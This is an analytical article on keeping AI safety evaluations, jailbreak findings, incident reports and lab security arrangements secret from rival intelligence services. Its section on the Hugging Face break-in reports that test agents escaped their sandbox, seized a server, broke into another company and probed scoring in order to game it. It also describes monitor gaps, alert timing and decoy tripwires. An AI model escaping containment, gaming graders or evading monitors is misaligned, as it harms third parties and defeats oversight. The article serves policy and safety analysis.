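# Can AI safety evaluations and security measures be kept secret from rival intelligence services?

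## What is there to keep secret, and from whom?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to do tasks such as writing text or code. The skill that lets a model repair a program may also let it break into one. The companies publish some of the test results. They keep the rest secret, along with much of what they know about their own defences against theft, and foreign intelligence services have reasons to want both.

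A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. In 2017, intruders broke into the network of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes an evaluation in which a model broke into a simulated version of that network after more than 246 separate actions. The evaluation found that this model, with the tools its testers gave it, can complete a long attack. The simulation doesn't show whether the model could do the same to a live network with defenders watching.

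Red-teaming is less scripted. People play the attacker, sometimes with the help of software, and look for ways to make a model, its safeguards or the company's defences fail. A safeguard is a measure that stops a released model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. If the developer had trained the Equifax model to refuse to attack networks, a red team would look for a jailbreak, a wording that gets the model to help anyway.

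Developers report some of these findings in a system card, a document published with a model that covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some also issue periodic risk reports, often redacted, on the dangers of their models and the state of their protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments base important release decisions partly on such tests. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

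Much of the debate about AI and espionage concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Weights are a file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but knowledge about the model is harder to confine.

### Five kinds of information

| Kind | What it includes | What a rival mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Test scores, demonstrations, discoveries made with the model | A clue to how far ahead the developer is, and evidence that a thing is possible |
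| Where its safeguards fail | Wordings and methods that get past refusals and filters | A way to misuse the model |
| Test questions and methods | Question sets, scoring rules, the software that testers build around a model | A hint about how to build |
| Incidents | Break-ins, leaks, misuse, models acting outside their instructions | Knowledge of which attacks worked and which the developer noticed |
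| Security arrangements | Protection of weights, documents, premises and staff, with its known gaps | A way to attack the developer |

A finding about what an AI model can do usually gives a rival information but not a weapon. A case from December 2026 was nearly an exception. AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and also spies on foreign ones, responded by urging a faster move to stronger standards. Nobody said publicly what the discoveries were, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a joint statement by the NSA and two other US cyber offices that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

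Just learning that AI had helped to find such a weakness would give a rival a reason to use its own models on the same mathematics. The method itself would be far more valuable. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted material in the hope of reading it later, so a working method could let them read archives they already hold.

A way around a safeguard has a different sort of value, because almost anyone can use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A jailbreak needs little more than an account with the service. But it may stop working once the developer repairs the filter, while a training technique can improve successive generations of models.

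Some test questions are harmless, but a good set about biological weapons identifies the steps that specialists consider hardest, which makes it something like a syllabus. Testers also build software around a model to find the upper limit of its abilities, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such software among the techniques that can raise a model's performance cheaply, without retraining. Leaked questions may hurt the developer more than they help the rival. If they get into a model's training data, the model's scores rise without any rise in ability, which Bengio and colleagues call data contamination, and the developer has to write a new test.

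The value of information about incidents and security arrangements depends heavily on how detailed it is. An intruder who reads the company's file on his own break-in learns whether the defenders saw him and what they think he took. Public admissions of weakness can reveal little by comparison. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A foreign service can conclude from this that an attempt is worth making, but it would not learn where to start, as it would from an internal list of the specific gaps.

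Any of the five kinds can also contain clues about intentions. A foreign analyst may draw conclusions from which abilities a developer tests for, which models it keeps off the market, and which results it takes to its government first. These clues are weak, because a developer that wants to fix security holes in networks and a government that wants to exploit them would both test whether a model can find them.

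The table separates kinds of information that documents usually mix. A full internal report on an evaluation like the Equifax one might contain four of them: the model's success rate, the tools the testers supplied, the wording that got past the model's refusals, and the way the company sealed off the test network. A developer who wants to publish only the success rate must go through the report line by line to remove the rest.

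### How one finding reaches many people

Suppose a red-team tester finds a prompt that gets an unreleased model to explain a step in growing a dangerous virus, which it should refuse to explain. The case and the head counts are invented, but the route is ordinary.

The tester copies the wording and the answer into her notes, and the company's servers log the session. She posts both in the red team's chat channel to ask whether anyone has seen this before, and twelve colleagues read the post. A contract biologist checks whether the answer is correct. The tester then writes a report. Twenty engineers who work on refusals and filters need the exact wording because they must reproduce the fault to repair it. Eight managers, who must decide whether the release goes ahead, see a slide with the subject, the severity and a date for the repair. The company sends the wording to an outside evaluator,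 where five people check that the repair holds. Ten officials and specialists in a government office, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, receive a summary.

By now 39 people have seen the wording and 57 know that the failure exists. They work for at least three organisations, each with its own computers, chat systems and cleaning staff. Everybody had a reason to be included, and nobody has been careless.

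Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the same spread for technical know-how, which sits in code, documents, messages, slides for leadership and people's heads. They argue that wider access increases exposure, and that small things are harder to protect than large ones because one person can memorise them. They studied techniques for improving AI, so extending their argument to safety findings is an inference, but it seems fair because the tester's phrase is shorter than most training methods and more people need its exact wording. Once the engineers fix the flaw, the phrase loses most of its value, but the report remains on several servers as a record of how the company tests and how quickly it fixes problems.

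The encryption discoveries of December 2026 went at least as far. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Oracle, signed a statement supporting the government's call for an upgrade, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something." How much detail each company received is not public. On 2 December a US official declined to say which companies had made the disclosures. Three days later The Free Press Journal, summarising a *Financial Times* report, wrote that US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both had software able to break certain encryption standards. That is a stronger claim than anything in the agencies' joint statement, and the retelling may have exaggerated it. If the account is right, the names stayed confidential for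 less than a week, but the method did not leak, as far as outsiders can tell.

### Who is collecting, and how

In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries and competitors with "significant technical capability" in AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). China gets most of the attention. Its main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security. Russia collects foreign intelligence chiefly through the SVR, a civilian agency, and the GRU, a military one. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

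The experts whom Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted for *AI Security Priorities* consistently reported that states were targeting US AI capabilities. Those making this claim have an interest in it, since officials want budgets and several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security, as the paper discloses. Court cases are stronger evidence, but there are few of them. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material and giving them to China, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. None of this evidence shows that states are targeting safety findings specifically. But those findings are kept in the same chat systems and documents as everything else, and tests on unreleased models describe systems that outsiders have not yet seen.

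Intelligence services collect in three main ways, which RAND's researchers break down into 44 narrower routes for technical know-how.

- **People.** Officers recruit, befriend, pay or blackmail those who have access; in one scenario that OpenAI uses to train its staff, a spy with a child in tow strikes up conversations with an employee at a San Francisco playground.
- **Networks.** Hackers enter the computers of a developer or one of its suppliers, as someone did in 2023 when OpenAI's internal messaging system was compromised and details of its system designs were exposed.
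- **Open sources.** Analysts read system cards, research papers and job advertisements, and they can question the public version of a model directly, a channel through which Chinese companies have also copied abilities from US models on a large scale, according to the US advisory described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*.

It is often unclear who is behind a particular attempt. In October 2026 US authorities charged a Saudi employee of OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record conversations with a device behind a conference room television. Clayton cited the arrest as a sign of how far people will go to catch up with the United States. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted, Mint reports, that prosecutors had charged his client under a recording law and had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or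 acting for a foreign state.

### Obtaining, believing and acting

Arguments about secrecy in AI tend to confuse whether a rival can obtain information with whether it would believe the information and whether it would then act differently. People who show that a document could leak often write as if they had also shown that the leak would affect a foreign government's plans, which requires separate evidence.

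Whether a rival service believes what it steals depends a good deal on whether it can check it. It could test a stolen copy of the tester's phrase by typing it into the released model, and its mathematicians could try out a stolen method for breaking encryption. But if it stole a report stating that an unreleased model can run a cyberattack without human help, it would have no model to test. Its analysts would have to ask whether the company was exaggerating for investors or for its own government, or whether somebody had planted the document. They would have reason to doubt a published system card too, because it comes from a company with a product to sell.

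A rival may believe new information and still act as before. The NSA's warning, for example, would only confirm the assumptions of a government that already stores encrypted traffic and assumes that US agencies use the best models available. Information changes a government's strategy only if it changes what the government can do, as a working decryption method might, or its threat belief, meaning what it thinks a rival can do to it and intends to do. A threat belief can also change without any theft. A government that knows its rival is hiding test results, but cannot get them, may assume that they are worse than they are.

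## What do developers publish, and what may they hold back?

The table of contents in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is about a hundred pages long, includes the line "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and another on the security of model weights. From the contents page alone, a foreign analyst can tell that Anthropic is withholding something and can guess that it concerns defences.

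Anthropic writes most freely about what its models can do. It rates the risk that they help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk that they help create new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. It devotes more than forty pages to whether a model might sabotage the organisation that uses it.

The company names its layers of safeguards: filters that check conversations as they happen, later review of traffic, manual vetting of customers it exempts from the filters, and rewards for outsiders who report ways to bypass the safeguards. It also discusses how available universal jailbreaks are, which defeat the safeguards on a wide range of requests. It devotes about two pages to the security of the weights.

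In its next report, in August, Anthropic both disclosed more and withheld more. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company revealed an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time, and said it had no plan to release the model.

But Anthropic withheld one incident altogether. It let its model Claude read the missing account and published Claude's criticism of the omission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also admitted that its system for monitoring its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) doesn't cover all of their work and can be switched off in simple ways. Only the unredacted version describes those weaknesses in detail. Anthropic said it wanted to keep them out of search indexes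 and training data. The mention of training data suggests that it had future models in mind as well as foreign spies, since a model trained on a description of the gaps might be able to use them.

Delays in publishing also keep information from readers. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, and he considers a month a long time at the present pace.

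According to Webull, Anthropic's policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. The policy also lets the company divide the unredacted text among several outside reviewers, so that no reviewer needs to see all of it.

The main reviewer so far has been METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and examines developers' claims about them. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions "justified on balance by publicly-stated rationales". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is also based on an unredacted copy. METR mentions in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that, for previous work, its reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version.

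Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is a real check, but it depends on the company being willing to grant access. According to The Next Web, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so by August. METR nevertheless published reviews of two sections of the August report in October and November.

### What the law requires

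Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own policy. In a footnote to the February report, it says it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to publish test questions, jailbreaks or a list of known gaps.

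Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. The law exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests, though from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

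The law allows a developer to redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which leaves a copy that a spy could steal.

SB 53 does little about espionage itself. Developers must report the theft of model weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign service's secret copying of a model would not by itself have to be reported. The statute does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million for large developers. That gives a foreign analyst some reason to believe what a system card states, but not to assume that the card is complete.

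New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law in many respects but sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident.

Under the European Union's rules, developers disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. It publishes only summaries of these, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may leave out anything that would weaken its protections or expose sensitive commercial information.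 Signatories must report a serious breach, such as a theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days, even if no one is hurt.

The Act requires officials who receive this information to keep it confidential. EU residents can request documents from the Commission under its general access rules, but the Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

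Politicians can ask a company for information that no statute requires it to publish. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests, and a group of US lawmakers led by congressman Greg Casar sent the company a list of questions. Casar's office published a follow-up letter listing the questions that Anthropic "failed to fully answer". They include which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how close a model had come to obtaining money. The letter also links to Anthropic's reply, so anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can compare the two and see which subjects Anthropic would rather not discuss.

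### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had a worse incident in the same summer and published much more about it. In July 2026 it was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Agents running on these models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, in a notice that it updated during the investigation. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour.

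OpenAI's technical report openly describes how its defences failed. The agents had no direct internet connection, but many of them shared one login to a software package server that could reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way to the internet.

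The alarm that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened came on 19 July, eleven days after that. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the report as an account of warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

A rival service could learn from this that, in early summer, OpenAI watched its research network less closely than its products, and that an alarm there did not necessarily stop anything. It could also learn that agents had obtained credentials connected with the service where OpenAI stores its secrets. Most of this information soon goes out of date. OpenAI says it has since removed the package server from that environment, cut outside connections and begun putting two separate layers of network isolation around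 its riskier work.

The plans in the report will stay useful to an attacker for longer. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also adding "deception-based tripwires", which are decoys that reveal an intruder. An attacker who reads this knows roughly how long he might have before somebody intervenes, and that some of what he finds may be decoys.

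In its report on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, as well as code and the agents' real messages, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It also refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". But Hugging Face had published its own shorter account in July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems, and OpenAI's staff had already shown some of the agents' messages at a security conference. Anyone could compare these with OpenAI's timeline, which times many events to the minute. A developer also can't redact the copy of the evidence that the victim of an incident holds.

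METR had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could publish. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

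Each cut that METR marks was made to protect "IP", or intellectual property, and has little to do with network security. OpenAI allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred. OpenAI also had some quantitative details and part of an agent's name removed. This suggests that OpenAI was more concerned with protecting how it builds models than with hiding that its monitoring had failed.

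That comparison has a weakness, because the agreement excluded the defences from METR's investigation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the planned repairs were out of scope. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. A foreign analyst therefore has independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but only the company's account of most of what went wrong inside OpenAI's network.

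METR's independent evidence added important detail to OpenAI's account, which describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

### Does it help to hide the defences?

Anthropic says it limits what it shares about its security so that attackers have less to exploit. By contrast, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily replace its equipment and retrain everyone who uses it. Kerckhoffs's principle still guides the design of encryption. The most widely used ciphers are public, and the main reason to trust them is that many experts have attacked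 them for years without success.

OpenAI's experience in July supports Kerckhoffs. The agents had no map of the network, but they found the way out by trial and error and discovered flaws in the package server that its maker didn't know about. A hidden layout hinders a human intruder who has to move carefully, but it hinders hundreds of agents less because they can try one route after another and share the results. OpenAI concluded that a company should assume such attackers will find any mistake in its set-up, and should use several independent barriers so that no single mistake lets them through.

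An isolation barrier is almost as effective when outsiders know it exists. In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and was having unreleased models try to break out of it. If the isolation works, an attacker who has read this still has to defeat it.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a poorer guide for defences that depend on the attacker not knowing the details. A decoy file is useless once the intruder knows which file it is. Filters on a model's answers have a similar problem, since someone who knows exactly what they react to can look for wording that avoids it, and nobody has yet shown how to build a filter that stays reliable when the attacker knows everything about it. The principle also gives no reason to publish a flaw that hasn't been fixed. OpenAI reported a flaw in the package server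 to its maker on 6 July, and later worked with the maker to check the repairs. Secrecy in that case was meant to protect other users of the product, and was needed only until they could fix the flaw.

Kerckhoffs's reason for trusting the key suggests sorting details by how quickly the company could change them if an enemy learned them. It can change a password in minutes and move a decoy in a day or so, but it can't quickly replace its buildings or the experienced employees who have access to the weights. Those employees' names deserve more protection than the fact that the company limits access.

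Keeping an attacker ignorant can also backfire. The agents in ExploitGym didn't know how the scoring program worked. They concluded from the published paper about the test that the program would check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents lost days of effort to this mistake, as a defender would hope, but it was also the main reason they broke into another company.

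Much of the case for openness is that outsiders find mistakes that insiders overlook. METR's list of publications describes two exercises that tested this. In March 2026 the organisation reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from Redwood, had a similar result. A developer can evidently get some of the benefit of openness by showing its defences only to a few skilled people. The benefit is much smaller than for a public cipher, because one or two people can't test a system in three weeks as thoroughly as a whole profession can over decades.

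Complete silence also prevents readers from telling whether a redacted page hides a strong defence or the lack of one. Anthropic seems to have got the balance about right in August, when it told the public that its monitoring system's coverage had gaps, which customers and regulators need to know, but withheld the details that would help someone exploit them. Its omission of the incident is harder to defend on the public record, because readers can't tell whether publishing it would have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

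## What can a rival learn without breaking in?

Once a developer releases a model, a foreign intelligence service can test it for little more than the price of a subscription. It can ask the model to find flaws in a program or to attack a simulated network, then score the results as the developer's own testers would. It can do this without the system card, and it may trust its own results more than the developer's because it knows how it got them.

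OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, but Fox News reports that proxy services there openly resell access to US models. Testing a model also takes few queries. A test with 500 questions and ten attempts at each needs 5,000 exchanges. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, enough for about 3,200 such tests.

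The developer may never notice a rival testing its model. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service as well as through Anthropic. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Amazon receives the requests sent through its service and promises customers not to share them with the makers of the models. A few thousand questions sent that way would look like ordinary business. A government with its own weapons specialists may even judge some of the answers better than the developer can.

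A developer that leaves an alarming score out of a system card can therefore expect to hide it from journalists for longer than from a competent intelligence service. The same goes for weak safeguards, because a rival can look for jailbreaks without having the red team's list, and it can keep quiet about those it finds.

A rival testing a model from outside can't measure everything somebody could do with it after getting past its safeguards. Developers test for this by training versions of the model not to refuse, or by running it with the filters off. Outsiders have to test it with the safeguards on, so if it refuses a question about a dangerous virus, they can't tell whether it could have answered. Each jailbreak they find brings them closer to the developer's result. But when they fail, they can't tell whether they have reached the limit of the model's abilities or of their own skill at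 getting around refusals, so they can only establish a minimum. Models with published weights are an exception, because anyone can run them privately and train the refusals away.

An outsider also can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". Even with a released model, the developer's staff can compare versions from different stages of training and read the full reasoning behind an answer, which many US developers hide from customers.

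### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also use a model's answers to improve its own model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. It is common and often legitimate, as when developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

1. The company with the weaker model writes a large number of prompts for a skill that it wants, such as repairing software.
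2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It removes duplicates and mistakes, sometimes with the stronger model's help.
4. It trains its own model on what is left. For each example, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model becomes more likely to produce the recorded answer.

The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's repeated attempts at a hard problem, and training then reinforces whatever earned good grades. CNAS gives the example of translating a large program into another programming language with every feature intact, a task that only a capable model can grade.

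In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look suspicious for a busy customer. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* lists what each company allegedly wanted. DeepSeek used Claude largely as a grader. Moonshot concentrated on reasoning and the use of software tools, and MiniMax, with more than 13 million of the exchanges, on coding and tools. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A foreign service with the same preparation could start testing a new release just as quickly.

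The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that Anthropic had "high confidence" in the attribution, which it based on internet addresses and other technical traces. The three companies hadn't replied to Fox News when it published the story. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns, so the campaigns are not proof of an intelligence operation.

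Others have made similar charges. In the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. In April the White House's science office accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of distilling US models on an industrial scale. In September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. Beijing routinely rejects US accusations of technology theft.

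How much the Chinese companies gained is uncertain. Klein called the improvement "meaningful" and "substantial" but couldn't quantify it. CNAS explains that measuring it properly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require material that only the Chinese companies have.

The volume of text is easier to estimate. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI put the 16 million exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. CNAS claims that even a third of Anthropic's total would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude", but on these figures a third would be about eight to twenty-one times as large.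 DeepSeek must also have had much less than a third, because MiniMax had most of the exchanges. The exchanges still contain a great deal of material. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't have gone to this trouble for nothing. That is plausible, but it is evidence only of what they expected to gain.

### What the answers reveal about safeguards

A patient outsider can map a model's refusals fairly well. He can vary a question until the answer changes to find roughly where the boundary lies. If the model begins to answer and the service cuts it off, he can guess that a separate filter blocked the rest. If he repeats the same questions every month, he can see what the developer has fixed. He can also learn something about what the developer watches for from which of his accounts are banned, and a network that replaces thousands of banned accounts has had many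 chances to learn this.

A rival who hasn't broken in can't see why a filter reacted, what examples its makers trained it on, or which faults the red team has found but not yet fixed. He also doesn't know whether a question that got through went unnoticed or is waiting for a human reviewer. Testing the system carries a risk that reading a stolen report would not, because every successful jailbreak is recorded in somebody's logs, where the developer may find it and repair the fault.

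Distillation is a poor way to learn how safeguards work. The targets that Just Security lists are all skills, and a company that wants those skills can leave the refusals out of its training data. Distillation also doesn't copy filters that run alongside the stronger model. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep much of the stronger model's ability with weaker restrictions on its use. If so, a rival can gain a dangerous ability without understanding the defences around it.

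### Learning from silence

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh to read foreign journals. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he was looking for responses from physicists abroad. He found none. He also found almost nothing else about nuclear fission, although physicists had published about a hundred papers on it in 1939, and the best-known American specialists seemed to have dropped the subject.

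From 1940, American physicists agreed to send their papers on fission to a committee that held back anything of possible military use. Flyorov correctly guessed that papers were being withheld and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. After letters to a senior official and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov failed, he wrote to Stalin in April and urged him to restart Soviet research on uranium.

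The silence was informative because a steady flow of papers had stopped within a short time, and Flyorov was one of the few people who would notice. He could have been wrong, since the war had also moved physicists from their usual subjects to radar. He also couldn't learn from the journals how far the Americans had got or which methods they were using.

Popular accounts that credit the letter with starting the Soviet bomb project probably overstate its influence. Soviet spies had been reporting on British plans for a bomb since the autumn of 1941, and historians disagree about how much the letter influenced the government's decision in September 1942 to resume uranium research. The missing papers could still provide confirmation that didn't depend on a spy, because the British could have planted a false report with an agent but could hardly have faked a two-year gap in American physics journals.

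AI companies are harder to read in this way because they have never published everything. A company may stop reporting a test because it found something alarming, because the test became too easy, or because it doesn't want to help a competitor. Commercial secrecy leaves a foreign analyst with many such omissions to interpret.

Cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, is closer to the physics of 1939 because its researchers routinely publish their attacks. WPXI notes that Anthropic had already published cryptographic weaknesses found with Claude's help. If a company like that suddenly stopped publishing, specialists would notice.

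Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, summarises reports in the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Only a small, separate team at each company was to continue, in close coordination with the agency. OpenAI had reportedly walled off its work on the subject even earlier. By 4 December neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request, but the NSA had itself publicly revealed that there was something to keep secret.

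### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA issued two seemingly conflicting statements about the same discoveries. In its own release it called the discoveries, together with the older worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

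The second statement, which the NSA issued with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, denied "an immediate and widespread threat". This is compatible with the first statement, because it rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. There could still be an immediate threat to a few targets, or a widespread one some years from now. The two statements also had different readers. Operators of military networks have to plan for a well-funded, patient enemy, while banks and the general public mainly needed to hear that their accounts were in no immediate danger.

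A foreign analyst might discount the reassurance, since the agencies reached it in consultation with the companies that had made the discoveries, and both had reasons to avoid a panic. But the analyst would also have had the view of Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that he told the *Financial Times* that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid", and that there was no immediate danger.

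#### Two discoveries in one week

It wasn't clear at first whether the agencies were referring to research Anthropic had published two days earlier. An unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics of lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of the main post-quantum standards depend on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. Outside cryptographers were even less concerned. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell thought the method would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and that Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan saw no improved attack on the adopted standards.

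A careful reader could have used the official texts to tell the two discoveries apart. As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The NSA would hardly have pushed everyone towards those standards if it had been responding to a new flaw in them. A US official then confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Hindustan Times carried, that the warning concerned a different discovery.

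Anthropic thus published one cryptographic finding and withheld another within a few days. Treating them differently is easy to defend. Nobody can use the published lattice result to read messages, and governments are about to rely on lattice methods for decades, so now is a good time for outsiders to look for problems. The withheld finding affects encryption that people already use. CyberScoop had earlier reported that Anthropic was asking how researchers, companies and governments should respond if a model found a flaw in cryptography that protects critical infrastructure, and that the company had no settled answer.

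#### What the announcement gave away

Officials didn't say which systems were affected, but they named the post-quantum standards as the remedy. Those standards replace public-key cryptography, the methods that let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line or check each other's signatures, but not the ciphers that then scramble the message itself. A rival could infer that the new weaknesses are probably in the older public-key methods, the most common of which are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

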